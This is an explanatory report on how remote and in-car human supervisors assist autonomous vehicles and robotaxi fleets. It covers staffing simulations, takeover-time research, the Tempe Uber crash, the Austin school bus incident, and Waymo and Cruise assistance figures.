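Wolf and Diermeyer's experts said an intervention could end when the operator requests a return to self-driving, when the vehicle offers it, or automatically. When an assistant draws a path, for example, the path can include the point where the vehicle resumes its own route. In each case, the vehicle should first check that it can drive without help. Switching while moving would save the time it takes to brake and set off again, but it remains unclear whether the vehicle should stop for the handover.

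If the vehicle can stop safely at any point, the operator can leave early. In the blocked-lane example, watching the car drive past the obstacle takes 30 seconds. If the operator leaves instead, and one car in five gets stuck again and needs 50 seconds of another person's time, the average is 10 seconds per car, so leaving early saves 20 seconds. It saves operator time as long as fewer than 60 percent of the cars get stuck again. But a car that gets stuck halfway around the obstacle may stop in the oncoming lane, so the operator should stay at least until it is back on its own side.

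Merging leaves less room for error. Suppose a supervisor is steering an AV that is 4 seconds from the merge point when the only highway car nearby changes lanes. Handing back control then would free the supervisor a few seconds sooner. But if another car moved into the gap, a second takeover would need 5 to 8 seconds, and the AV would reach the merge point before the supervisor regained control.

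Hickert and colleagues keep the supervisor until the merge is over, so staffing doesn't depend on early releases that busy traffic might prevent. This also makes staffing easier to plan, because they can calculate an upper limit on how long each merge will occupy a supervisor. The resulting teams may be somewhat larger than necessary.

A fleet could release some supervisors earlier by using the reachability check again, this time to show that no highway car could reach the merge point before the AV had finished merging. If the AV needed another 10 seconds, a highway car at 30 m/s could cover up to 375 metres in that time, assuming the same maximum acceleration as before. Every lane from which a car could reach the merge point would have to be clear for at least that distance. Busy highways would rarely be that clear, so the check would save little supervisor time where supervisors are in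 most demand.

### Speed and correctness

Waymo measures its agents on "correctness and handling time". Motional measures how often its agents complete an interaction successfully and how long they take to connect and resolve it. Both companies therefore have a reason to discourage careless answers, but success and speed can conflict. An agent who studies the scene for another ten seconds may notice a cyclist behind a van, but will score worse on speed than a colleague who approves the path immediately.

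Counting repeat calls may not solve this. Suppose careful agents take 30 seconds per call and give a wrong answer 2 percent of the time, while hasty ones take 20 seconds and are wrong 20 percent of the time. If every wrong answer leads to another call of the same length, the careful agents average 30.6 seconds per solved problem and the hasty ones average 25. The hasty agents still look more efficient, although they are wrong ten times as often.

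The quickest kinds of input can also be the hardest to correct. Brecht and colleagues' experts ranked correcting the software's picture first for speed but last for controllability, which includes how well an operator can choose and carry out countermeasures. They ranked direct steering the opposite way on both. The vehicle's own checks catch some bad advice but not all of it, as the school bus case shows.

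Speed is also easier to measure than accuracy. A computer can time every call, but someone has to review an answer to judge whether it was right. Waymo and Tesla both review samples of their agents' work. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous and a supervisor reviews 50 answers at random, the supervisor has about a 5 percent chance of finding a dangerous one. A company would therefore know an agent's speed precisely long before it knew much about the agent's rare but serious mistakes.

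Waymo withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining, which gives agents a strong reason to be careful. But this works only for mistakes that someone discovers. A company could find more of them by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into the live requests, including some in which the vehicle's proposed path is unsafe. It could then use handling time to decide how many agents it needs, and judge individual agents mainly on whether they notice the unsafe paths.

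## How much human time is saved compared with constant supervision?

In a rough example by Hickert and colleagues, one person can supervise every highway merge for 18 vehicles. Each vehicle needs a human for 5.55 percent of its trip, so this saves about 94 percent of the human time that constant supervision would take.

For vehicles in general, the paper gives figures of both 52 and 66 per supervisor. The 66 comes from an earlier version, which considered an average speed of 40 mph as well as 50. At 40 mph, the trip lasts 22.5 minutes, so the same 60 seconds of human time covers more driving. The later version dropped the slower speed but kept the 66.

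Both figures assume that cars need no supervisor on non-highway roads, which account for two thirds of US driving. If a person had to watch the car on those roads, the saving would be less than a third.

### A simulated day on Californian interstates

The 2024 simulation by Hickert and colleagues replaced these round numbers with estimates from traffic data. Their method, DISCES (Data-Informed Safety-Critical Event Simulation), reconstructs the interstate traffic of Los Angeles, Orange and San Bernardino counties on Wednesday 1 August 2018:

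1. Roadside sensors supply vehicle counts for every 30 seconds of the day.
2. Software finds routes and traffic flows that roughly reproduce those counts, then simulates every vehicle second by second on a lane-by-lane map.
3. The researchers mark a merge point wherever the road has fewer lanes going out than coming in. This includes many on-ramps as well as places where a lane ends. There are 1,097 merge points, 616 of them in Los Angeles County.
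4. For each second, they count the AVs for which the reachability trigger, with its 5-second horizon, would call a supervisor.

The simulation can estimate how many people a similar day would require, but it can't recreate particular near misses. The researchers ran it with AVs making up 25, 50 and 75 percent of traffic, and with each of the three AV types (unconnected, connected and cooperative).

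The researchers compared the results with two baselines. The first assigns a supervisor to every AV merge, even onto an empty highway. The second is constant supervision, with one person per AV for as long as it is on an interstate. This version is unusually efficient because a supervisor can switch to a new vehicle the moment the old one leaves the interstate, which a safety driver sitting in the car could not do.

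The table shows the most supervisors needed at any one second. The last three columns use the reachability trigger.

| County and AV share | Constant supervision | Every merge | Unconnected | Connected | Cooperative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles, 25% | 5,067 | 38 | 32 | 29 | 25 |
| Orange, 25% | 3,406 | 42 | 24 | 22 | 24 |
| San Bernardino, 25% | 3,400 | 46 | 22 | 20 | 20 |
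| Los Angeles, 75% | 15,329 | 82 | 67 | 49 | 38 |
| Orange, 75% | 10,025 | 101 | 59 | 41 | 37 |
| San Bernardino, 75% | 10,171 | 111 | 49 | 30 | 30 |

With cooperative AVs, the peak is more than 99 percent lower than under constant supervision in every scenario, and 34 to 73 percent lower than with a supervisor for every merge.

### Where the saving comes from

In Los Angeles County with 25 percent AVs, the peak number of supervisors needed falls from 5,067 to 25. Leaving the AVs unwatched between merges accounts for 5,029 of the reduction of 5,042. The reachability trigger accounts for another six, and connection and cooperation together account for seven.

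Nearly all of the saving therefore comes from assuming that AVs can drive alone between merges, which the simulation does not test. If they can, the trigger and cooperation matter, since a company would much rather employ 25 people than 38. But even a perfect trigger could reduce the number of people needed in this example by at most a few dozen more.

Averaged over the day, constant supervision would occupy 2,653 people in Los Angeles County, and the trigger with unconnected AVs would occupy 8.1. If all 32 supervisors needed at the peak stayed on duty around the clock, they would be busy only a quarter of the time, but paid hours would still be 98.8 percent lower than with constant supervision.

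### Six seconds per merge

The simulation counts a supervisor as busy only while the AV could reach the merge point within 5 seconds. At the average speed in Los Angeles County, 22 m/s, each merge occupies the supervisor for about 6 seconds, well below the 15 to 60 seconds the researchers estimated in their earlier paper.

This difference explains most of the gap between the rough estimate and the simulation. With a supervisor for every merge, an average of 10 people cover 2,653 AVs in the simulation, or 265 each. If each merge took 60 seconds instead of 6, one person could cover about 27 AVs, which is not far from the original 18.

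The table applies longer handling times to the same county with the trigger, unconnected AVs and a 25 percent AV share.

| Time per merge | Average supervisors busy | AVs per busy supervisor | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 seconds | 8 | 328 | 99.7% |
| 30 seconds | 41 | 66 | 98.5% |
| 60 seconds | 81 | 33 | 97% |

The percentage saved hardly changes, but the team becomes up to ten times as large.

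Hickert and colleagues also leave out breaks and the time a supervisor needs between tasks. A 10-second pause after every 30-second merge would add a third to the load. Breaks matter less for the comparison, because people who watch one car all day need them too. The simulation covers only one ordinary weekday. Even on that day, demand spiked in Los Angeles County in the afternoon, which the researchers use to show how unpredictable it can be.

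### What cooperation and pooling add

Hickert and colleagues count cooperative AVs as having the lowest peak number of supervisors in seven of the nine combinations of county and AV share, including two ties in San Bernardino County with connected AVs that don't make room. Connected AVs had a lower peak in Orange County at a 25 percent AV share (22 supervisors against 24) and in San Bernardino County at 50 percent (27 against 33).

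The result for Orange County may be due to chance, because a peak depends on a single busy second. Averaged over the day, cooperation did reduce the number of busy supervisors there, from 6.3 to 5.8. But in San Bernardino County, it did not lower the average at any AV share. Hickert and colleagues suggest that making room matters less where highways have little traffic.

Cooperation also slowed San Bernardino's traffic by 3.1 percent when AVs made up 75 percent of it, the largest loss of speed in the study. The county's interstates carried an average of about 6,800 vehicles at once in that scenario, so the slowdown would add roughly 200 vehicle-hours of travel time for every hour of the day. Cooperative AVs kept about nine fewer supervisors busy than unconnected AVs, and no fewer than connected AVs. If travellers' time counts, cooperation lost far more human time than it saved.

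The benefit is larger when measured in coverage. Hickert and colleagues fixed the team at the size that cooperative AVs needed, then used the loss formula to compare them with unconnected AVs in the busiest hour. Cooperative AVs gained an average of 3.67 "nines", each of which means ten times fewer unanswered calls. The gain was one nine when AVs made up 25 percent of traffic, four at 50 percent and six at 75 percent, so a company would benefit least in the early years. (These gains assume that the mislabelled service rate in the 2024 paper is only a notation error.)

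They also found that using a single team for all three counties reduces the number of supervisors more when the required coverage is higher. With cooperative AVs at 25 percent of traffic, 99 percent coverage would require a daily average of 37 supervisors in total for three separate teams and 27 for a single team. For 99.9999 percent coverage, the numbers are 63 and 41.

### Do AVs need help between merges?

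In 2023, MIT News described highway cruising as one of the easier tasks that AVs could handle on their own. Waymo later allowed its robotaxis onto freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its remote staff do not watch any vehicle continuously.

In November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways after several robotaxis entered active construction zones, and the company then stopped freeway driving across the US. *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (Planetizen, 2026) remarks that the roads people expected to be easiest for AVs now seem to be the hardest. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the recall notice lists at least eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6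 November, but a few days later three more vehicles entered lanes closed off with cones.

Eleven known incidents in about six weeks is a small number for Waymo's fleet of around 3,000 robotaxis. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* says Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them. If a person had stepped in each time, the extra work would have been negligible. But when a car fails to recognise a closed lane, nothing prompts it to request help.

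A company could instead assign a supervisor to every AV that enters a known construction zone. If AVs spent 1 percent of their interstate time in such zones, this would occupy an average of 27 people in the Los Angeles example, over three times as many as the merges do. The total saving would still be nearly 99 percent.

But this works only for places the company knows about in advance. In an interview for KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), the journalist Andrew Hawkins described another incident, in which a robotaxi failed to detect some of a highway patrol officer's hand signals and came very close to the officer. No map would have shown where the officer would be. Hawkins also pointed out that network delay becomes a serious problem for remote help at 70 mph. If only a person who is already watching can protect against such events, the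 AV needs constant supervision again and most of the time saved is lost.

### Watching several vehicles at once

A compromise is for one person to watch several vehicles continuously and pass any problem to a colleague. Bogg and Birrell (2025), in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, tested how many vehicles a person can watch by having 24 people monitor three to nine simulated AVs in a suburban setting. They only had to identify vehicles that might need help, which a separate operator would then deal with. Participants were most aware of the situation with five vehicles and monitored best with five to seven.

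The study concludes that people can temporarily manage nine vehicles without a significant loss of performance. But Coventry University's summary of the research, *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), reports that performance dropped considerably at nine.

With five vehicles per person, monitoring takes 80 percent less human time than constant supervision, and with seven it takes 86 percent less. At the Los Angeles peak, monitoring would need about 1,010 people at five vehicles each, or 720 at seven, instead of 5,067. These figures exclude the operators who deal with the problems. About once every ten minutes in the experiment, each vehicle presented a situation designed to prompt a call. If each call took an operator one minute, the saving with five vehicles per person would fall from 80 to 70 percent. But the researchers chose that rate to keep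 participants engaged, and real vehicles might need help much less often.

These ratios probably don't apply to highways. Participants took an average of 13 seconds to respond, which is acceptable for a vehicle stuck at a junction, but a car travelling at 30 m/s covers 390 metres in that time.

People who watch vehicles can also create extra work. Some participants intervened too often, even with only three vehicles to monitor. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) found that 54 percent of these unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out. The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely participants were to step in, whether or not it needed help. When the vehicle did not ask for help, they left it alone 94 percent of the time. A company that adds watchers to catch missed problems should therefore expect more false alarms, although better information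 about why a vehicle has stopped could prevent some of them.

### Savings across a whole country

If AVs can drive alone most of the time, the saving depends almost entirely on how often they call an operator and how long each call lasts. The earlier estimate of 19,072 remote operators for the whole US comes from *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2020). It is based on 25.3 million vehicles on the road in the busiest hour of the day shift and 17.7 million in the busiest hour of the night shift. Goodall doubled the number of staff because operators would work 12-hour shifts for four days and then have four days off.

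Constant supervision on the same shifts would take about 86 million people. The table compares this number with Goodall's results for five-minute calls.

| Hours of driving between calls | Operators employed | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7,193,604 | 92% |
| 10 | 724,424 | 99.2% |
| 44 | 166,328 | 99.8% |
| 397 | 19,072 | 99.98% |

A saving of "over 99 percent" can therefore describe fleets with very different staffing needs. The savings in the second and last rows differ by less than one percentage point, but the fleet in the second row needs 38 times as many operators.

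Stricter limits on unanswered calls make much less difference in a pool this large. With calls every 397 hours, Goodall found that tightening the target failure rate from one in a hundred to one in a billion required only 6.3 percent more operators.

Goodall also applied the method to Uber, whose drivers worked about 1.2 billion hours in 2018. Remote operators would need 158,000 to 780,000 hours a year to supervise the same trips, a reduction of 99.94 to 99.99 percent. This again assumes one call of one to ten minutes every 397 hours. If vehicles needed five minutes of help every hour, the reduction would be about 91 percent, based on Goodall's staffing figures.

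The rate of one call every 397 hours is the weakest part of the estimate. It is based partly on disengagements that test drivers initiated. Goodall warns that future AVs may call more often, partly because test cars probably failed to recognize some situations in which they needed a human.

### A person in the car

The saving is harder to measure for someone who rides in an AV and takes over only for difficult moments. Hickert and colleagues give the example of a 5-second merge between two 10-minute stretches on different highways. If the car can merge without help, the person drives only 5 seconds less but gets 20 uninterrupted minutes.

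How much the saved time is worth depends on what the person wants to do with it. A 5-second interruption matters little to someone reading messages, but someone who wants to sleep may get no use out of either ten-minute stretch. Shortening the merge from 5 seconds to 3 would not help the passenger who wants to sleep, although it would save a remote team time.

A remote supervisor could also handle the merge for the passenger. The supervisor would spend 15 to 60 seconds on each merge, which is more than the passenger would save, so total working time would rise. But a passenger might gladly pay for a minute of someone else's attention to get 20 minutes of sleep.

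## Is a person called only when needed as reliable as one who watches all the time?

The answer depends on the problem. If a stopped robotaxi needs a way around a blocked lane, a supervisor on call is probably at least as reliable as a constant watcher, because there is time to study the scene. When an AV is merging, the supervisor has only seconds to do this. If the software doesn't recognise a danger, it calls nobody, and only someone already watching can help. But people are poor at watching for rare failures, so constant supervision is less reliable than it might seem.

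### Why watchers miss things

Attention tends to fade during a long, uneventful watch. People also check an automated system less closely once they trust it, which psychologists call automation complacency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official report on the Uber crash in Tempe, cites evidence of complacency from air traffic control, simulated industrial monitoring, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at detecting failures in a system that rarely fails, so better driving software can make the person watching it less reliable.

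A watcher may get very little practice at handling failures. At Goodall's rate of one call every 397 hours, someone who watched one car for 40 hours a week would see a problem about once every ten weeks. A supervisor who answered five-minute calls from a large fleet and was busy 80 percent of the time would handle nearly ten an hour. The supervisor also learns from each call that something needs attention, whereas a watcher has to notice it unprompted.

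### The Tempe crash

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 was under constant supervision. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road, keep her hands near the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and video of the operator.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
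| --- | --- |
| 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The software detected Herzberg but did not classify her as a pedestrian |
| 3.9 | The car left a curve, and Herzberg was where an attentive driver would normally look |
| 1.2 | The software determined that a collision was imminent |
| 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash. The operator was streaming a video on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel more than 500 metres.

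Uber's design depended on her paying attention. When the software recognised the emergency, it delayed braking for one second, partly to let her take control. Even after that second it did not brake hard, because Uber had programmed it to do so only when braking could prevent a collision, not just soften it. Uber had also disabled the automatic emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

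About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people per test car to one. Cameras faced the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. When testing resumed, Uber put two people in each car again and installed a system that alerts operators who look away for several seconds. More reliable watching therefore took two people per car, twice as many as studies usually assume for constant supervision.

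A remote supervisor on call would probably not have saved Herzberg either. A trigger that fired when the software predicted a collision would have given only 1.2 seconds of warning. The software had detected her earlier but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or other. After each change, it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path.

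### What a called supervisor does not know

A supervisor who answers a call is alert but starts without situation awareness, meaning knowledge of the scene, such as which vehicles are nearby and how fast they are moving. In a doctoral thesis on remote operation, Mutzenich (2022) argues that remote operators will inevitably have less situation awareness than someone in the vehicle.

Most of the evidence on how fast people take over comes from drivers already in the car. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), the review behind the 5-second horizon, covered 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. Mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some slow times reflect choice rather than ability, because drivers with more time use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat.

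The review also compared takeover times under different conditions within the same studies. Some of these comparisons rest on five or fewer studies.

| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
| --- | --- |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Traffic nearby | 0.49 seconds slower |
| Able to anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds faster |
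| Second takeover instead of first | 1.00 second faster |
| Alert with sound instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 seconds faster |

These times measure how soon a driver starts to act, which may be well before the driver has good control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* explains that researchers often stop timing when the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal past 10 percent. A driver can do either without knowing what is in the next lane. Zhang and colleagues note that some fast responses were dangerous, with severe braking or steering. They caution against using their averages to decide how much warning is safe, partly because the averages leave out participants who never reacted.

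Drivers take longer to understand the traffic than to start acting. In one simulator experiment, 90 percent of heavily distracted drivers had switched off the automated system within 7 to 8 seconds, but they needed 12 to 15 seconds to look at the mirror and the speedometer. Research on how early to warn drivers shows a similar gap. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites one study in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds of warning but most safely with 7. Another study found that situation awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds of warning.

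Reaction time and the time needed to regain control also depend on different things. In a simulator experiment with 30 people, *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* found an average reaction time of 3.12 seconds. The gap to the vehicle ahead and that vehicle's acceleration or braking had no significant effect on reaction time, but both affected how long drivers then took to bring the car under control. A supervisor's reaction time in an easy situation may therefore be a poor predictor of how long a difficult merge would take.

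The average also understates how long the slowest people take. In studies that reported both figures, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean takeover time was about 12 percent higher than the median, because a few people took much longer than the rest. If individual times follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for reaction times, with this skew and the overall mean of 2.72 seconds, about 7 percent of people would take more than 5 seconds to start acting, and 0.7 percent more than 8.

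Hiring more supervisors does not solve this problem. An urgent call succeeds only if the trigger fires, someone is free, that person is ready in time and the person then does the right thing. If these steps are independent, the chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{trigger fires}) \times \text{coverage} \times P(\text{ready in time}) \times P(\text{right action})$$

With illustrative values of 99 percent for the trigger, 99.9 percent for coverage, 93 percent for readiness and 98 percent for the right action, the product is 90.1 percent. Raising coverage to 99.9999 percent increases the product only to 90.2 percent. Once coverage is high, a fleet would therefore gain much more by giving supervisors extra time than by adding people.

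### Is a remote supervisor slower?

Remote supervisors probably take longer to respond than drivers in a car, who can feel the car's motion and look around. In a study by Schrank and colleagues, participants took 6 seconds or more on average just to accept a request, although the buses they were helping were not about to merge.

Researchers have started to study the later steps. Mutzenich's thesis examines how long a remote operator needs to build situation awareness, and whether extra information from the scene can help. *Investigating the Time Required by Remote Drivers to get into the Loop* (Reisinger, 2025) studies remote drivers who must both understand the scene and take control after a request. Until there is as much data on remote drivers as on drivers in cars, in-car averages are best treated as optimistic estimates for remote driving.

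The sequence that Wolf and Diermeyer's experts described avoids a rushed handover because the vehicle reaches a safe state before the operator takes over. An AV about to join a highway cannot wait for an operator this way.

### Does a merging AV give enough warning?

Hickert and colleagues allow 5 to 8 seconds for taking control, which is hard to reconcile with their estimate of 15 to 60 seconds for a whole supervised merge, including the time to understand the scene. The figures are consistent at the low end, where a supervisor might spend 5 seconds taking over and 10 seconds driving, but at the high end they are consistent only if the supervisor spends most of the minute driving. A supervisor who needed 20 seconds to understand the traffic would gain control long after the AV had merged.

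Supervisors have even less time in the 2024 simulation, where a merge in Los Angeles County occupies a supervisor for about 6 seconds on average. If the supervisor needs 5 seconds to take over, only about one second is left for driving.

Hickert and colleagues reply that real warnings are longer, because vehicles rarely accelerate as hard as the trigger assumes. How much longer depends on the vehicle's speed. With a horizon of $h$ seconds and an assumed maximum acceleration of $a$, a vehicle at a constant speed $v$ that has just come within reach of the merge point gets there in

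$$T = h + \frac{ah^2}{2v}$$

With the same maximum acceleration as before, 1.5 m/s², the formula gives the following times.

| Vehicle's constant speed | 5-second horizon | 8-second horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 m/s (22 mph) | 6.9 seconds | 12.8 seconds |
| 20 m/s (45 mph) | 5.9 seconds | 10.4 seconds |
| 30 m/s (67 mph) | 5.6 seconds | 9.6 seconds |

The argument is therefore reasonable for slow traffic but weak for highway speeds. A vehicle that slows down gives more time, but a safety margin shouldn't depend on that. The AV may also be closer to the merge point than the highway vehicle when the call goes out. In the earlier example, the AV had only 2.8 seconds left.

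A longer horizon would help more. To give 15 seconds of warning about a car at 30 m/s, the horizon would have to be about 11.6 seconds. But on the earlier ring road with 20 cars, an AV with that horizon would call a supervisor in about 86 percent of its merges, compared with about half with a 5-second horizon.

If calls in the region with 400 an hour rose by the same proportion, to about 680, and each lasted 10 seconds longer, the region would need 18 supervisors instead of 11 for 99.9 percent coverage. Constant supervision of its roughly 300 AVs would take 300 people, so the longer warning would still save 94 percent of the labour. With so much labour saved either way, calling supervisors as late as possible to save a few seconds seems unwise.

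Short ramps make this harder. An AV travelling at 20 m/s would need to start checking for conflicts about 330 metres before the merge point, which may be before it reaches the ramp, when the software has less information about the traffic ahead. One option is to let supervisors watch the approach for several seconds before taking control, and release them if no conflict develops.

### Staying alert between calls

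Being on call avoids the boredom of a long watch only if calls are frequent enough. In the region with 400 calls an hour and 11 supervisors, each supervisor gets a call about every 100 seconds and is busy for 30 of them. A small fleet with ten calls an hour would need three supervisors for 99.9 percent coverage, but each would get a call about every 18 minutes and might well pick up a phone in between. In Zhang and colleagues' review, holding a device slowed drivers' responses by more than a second, a quarter of a 5-second horizon.

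Supervisors who are called infrequently could also get too little practice. Drivers in the review took over about a second faster on their second attempt, but they were often repeating the same scenario, so this doesn't show how long the benefit lasts or whether it carries over to a different problem. Waymo recertifies staff every six months, which may preserve their knowledge of the procedures without keeping their reactions fast.

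Even busy supervisors may get little practice at handling emergencies. If one call in 10,000 were a real emergency, a supervisor in the 400-call region would handle one about every seven working weeks. Simulated emergencies could provide more practice, ideally with the same screens and controls as live calls.

Another risk is that supervisors who get many harmless calls may come to expect that nothing is wrong. On the ring road, about 42 percent of calls with the 5-second horizon would involve a highway car due at the merge point within 2 seconds of the AV. With the 11.6-second horizon, the share falls to about 25 percent. A longer warning gives supervisors more time to understand the scene but also more reason to become complacent. Fleets could counter that complacency by showing clearly which car triggered the call and whether it is still a threat.

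### Switching between vehicles

Each call also involves a new vehicle, with a different road layout and traffic. Someone who watches one car knows what it has been doing for the past few minutes, but a supervisor who has just finished a merge must forget that scene and understand a new one. This is harder when a shared team covers a large region, because supervisors are less likely to know the road. In a busy period, a supervisor could finish a difficult merge and immediately have to take over another AV with 5 seconds' warning.

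A person supervising several vehicles can also have too much or too little to do. Bogg and Birrell's participants were more aware of the situation with five vehicles than with three, which suggests that having too few can harm attention. Someone who watches only one car may do worse than someone who watches several. But the participants only had to spot problems, so the experiment doesn't show that one person could watch five vehicles and also drive one of them.

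A harder second task slowed Schrank and colleagues' participants by 17 percent. The same slowdown would add almost a second to a 5-second takeover, so a fleet should not expect a supervisor to take over a merging AV while watching others.

### The school bus in Austin

A supervisor with enough time can still be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo robotaxi approached from the opposite direction in clear daylight and was the first vehicle to stop.

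The robotaxi sent its remote assistance team the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The robotaxi then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. There was no crash. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not yet determined the probable cause.

A slow connection is an unlikely explanation, because the stop arms were still out when the robotaxi moved. The agent was also in the US, where Waymo's delays are shorter than abroad. The agent either could not see the signals clearly or misjudged what was on the screen.

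Drivers at the scene also passed the bus. Six vehicles did so in all, including three before the robotaxi sent its question and one that followed the robotaxi. The case therefore doesn't show that remote agents are less careful than ordinary drivers. But the robotaxi had already stopped as the law required, and the remote agent's answer led it to pass the bus illegally.

It also tests all seven companies' claim to Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox said its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality or creates a safety risk. Waymo made the weaker claim that its software can reject a suggestion when it determines that doing so is appropriate.

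Such checks can work when the software has its own evidence. If an agent approves a path and a pedestrian steps into it, the vehicle can detect the pedestrian and stay stopped. The robotaxi in Austin, however, requested help because it was unsure whether the signals were active, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. A check for obstacles would not have helped if the lane ahead was clear. Vehicles are therefore least able to reject advice on the questions where they most need a human.

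The software could require stronger evidence before it leaves a safe stop. For example, it could stay behind a suspected school bus until a second agent, who had not seen the first agent's answer, confirmed that the signals were off. If each agent wrongly cleared the car to pass once in 1,000 such cases, and their mistakes were independent, both would do so once in a million. But two people looking at the same unclear picture may make the same mistake, so the second agent should also see other camera views or a recording of the bus as it stopped. The check would take more human time, but a stopped vehicle can usually wait.

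## How much human help do working robotaxi fleets use?

Robotaxi companies disclose how many people they have on duty more readily than how often those people help a vehicle. Waymo has published only staffing figures. Cruise, which no longer runs robotaxis, released some figures on both in 2023.

### What Waymo's 70 agents can reveal

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of just over 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. According to Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi*, the 70 include the team that deals with collisions and the police, so fewer were available for ordinary requests.

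Counting only moving vehicles lowers the number of vehicles per agent. Waymo's fleet drove about 4 million miles a week. If the average speed was 15 mph, about 1,600 vehicles were moving at once, or 23 per agent.

Dividing the agents' time by the distance driven avoids having to guess how many vehicles were moving:

1. Seventy agents on duty for all 168 hours of a week provide 11,760 agent-hours, or about 42.3 million seconds.
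2. Over 4 million miles, that is 10.6 staffed seconds per mile.
3. Over 400,000 trips, it is 106 staffed seconds per trip.

The time per trip includes help given while a vehicle was empty. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger.

At 15 mph, constant supervision would take 240 seconds of human time per mile, so Waymo's remote staffing was about 96 percent lower. The reduction was smaller than the 98.8 percent in the Californian simulation, but the simulated supervisors handled only merges, while Waymo's agents deal with many kinds of problem. Neither figure includes the people who drive out to retrieve stranded vehicles.

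Agents helped for at most 10.6 seconds per mile on average, assuming they were busy for their entire shifts. The actual amount depends on how much of that time they spent waiting, which Waymo has not disclosed. The same total could also come from many short interventions or a few long ones, so the table shows how many miles there would be between interventions in different cases.

| Share of time agents are busy | 10-second interventions | 1-minute interventions | 5-minute interventions |
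| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 3.8 miles | 23 miles | 113 miles |
| 50% | 1.9 miles | 11 miles | 57 miles |
| 75% | 1.3 miles | 7.6 miles | 38 miles |

All nine cases fit Waymo's staffing figures, though the longest distance is about 90 times the shortest. Vehicles may also send requests much more often than this, because requests that the software resolves before an agent looks at them take no agent time.

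UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* reports that by autumn 2026 Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles and provided over half a million paid rides a week. If 70 agents were still on duty, that would be 85 staffed seconds per trip. If the team had grown in proportion to the fleet, to 93 agents, it would be 113 seconds. Without a newer count of agents, we cannot tell whether each trip now takes more or less human time.

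### Cruise's figures from 2023

In 2023, The New York Times reported that Cruise's staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. According to Teslarati, Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied that this figure was how often vehicles started a remote session. Many sessions ended before a person looked at them, because the vehicles requested help before they were certain to need it. Many others were requests for confirmation that took seconds.

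Vogt also said that Cruise's vehicles received remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time, and a spokesperson said there was one session every four to five miles, according to Gizmodo's *cruise robotaxis require remote human assistance every 4 to 5 miles* (2023). At an average of 12 mph in city traffic, four to five miles take 20 to 25 minutes, so a session would last roughly 24 to 60 seconds, or 2 to 4 percent of that time. This is similar to the 33 to 51 seconds that people took to help a simulated shuttle bus in Schrank and colleagues' study.

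The Truth About Cars' *Shocker* reports that Cruise had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless vehicles. If each vehicle needed help 2 to 4 percent of the time, the assistants would have been busy for 30 to 80 percent of their shift. These numbers fit Cruise's claim that staff answered 98 percent of requests within 3 seconds. If 300 vehicles each needed help 3 percent of the time and shared 17 assistants, the assistants would answer 98.8 percent of requests immediately, according to Erlang's waiting formula.

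Waymo's upper limit of 10.6 seconds per mile is 4.4 percent of driving time at 15 mph, slightly above the top of Cruise's range. Waymo's agents were surely idle for part of their shifts, so the true share was lower. But the staffing figures alone don't prove that a Waymo vehicle needed less help in 2026 than a Cruise vehicle did in 2023.

Vogt thought that vehicles already needed so little help that reducing it further would save little money. With one assistant for every 15 vehicles, each vehicle uses four minutes of an assistant's paid time per hour. At a wage of $30 an hour, halving that would save about $1 per vehicle-hour. This is a minor saving for a few hundred cars, but for 20,000 vehicles driving 12 hours a day it is about $88 million a year. Waymo plans to have that many vehicles by the end of 2027, so it has much more reason than Cruise did to reduce the need for help.

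### Tesla's remote staff and safety monitors

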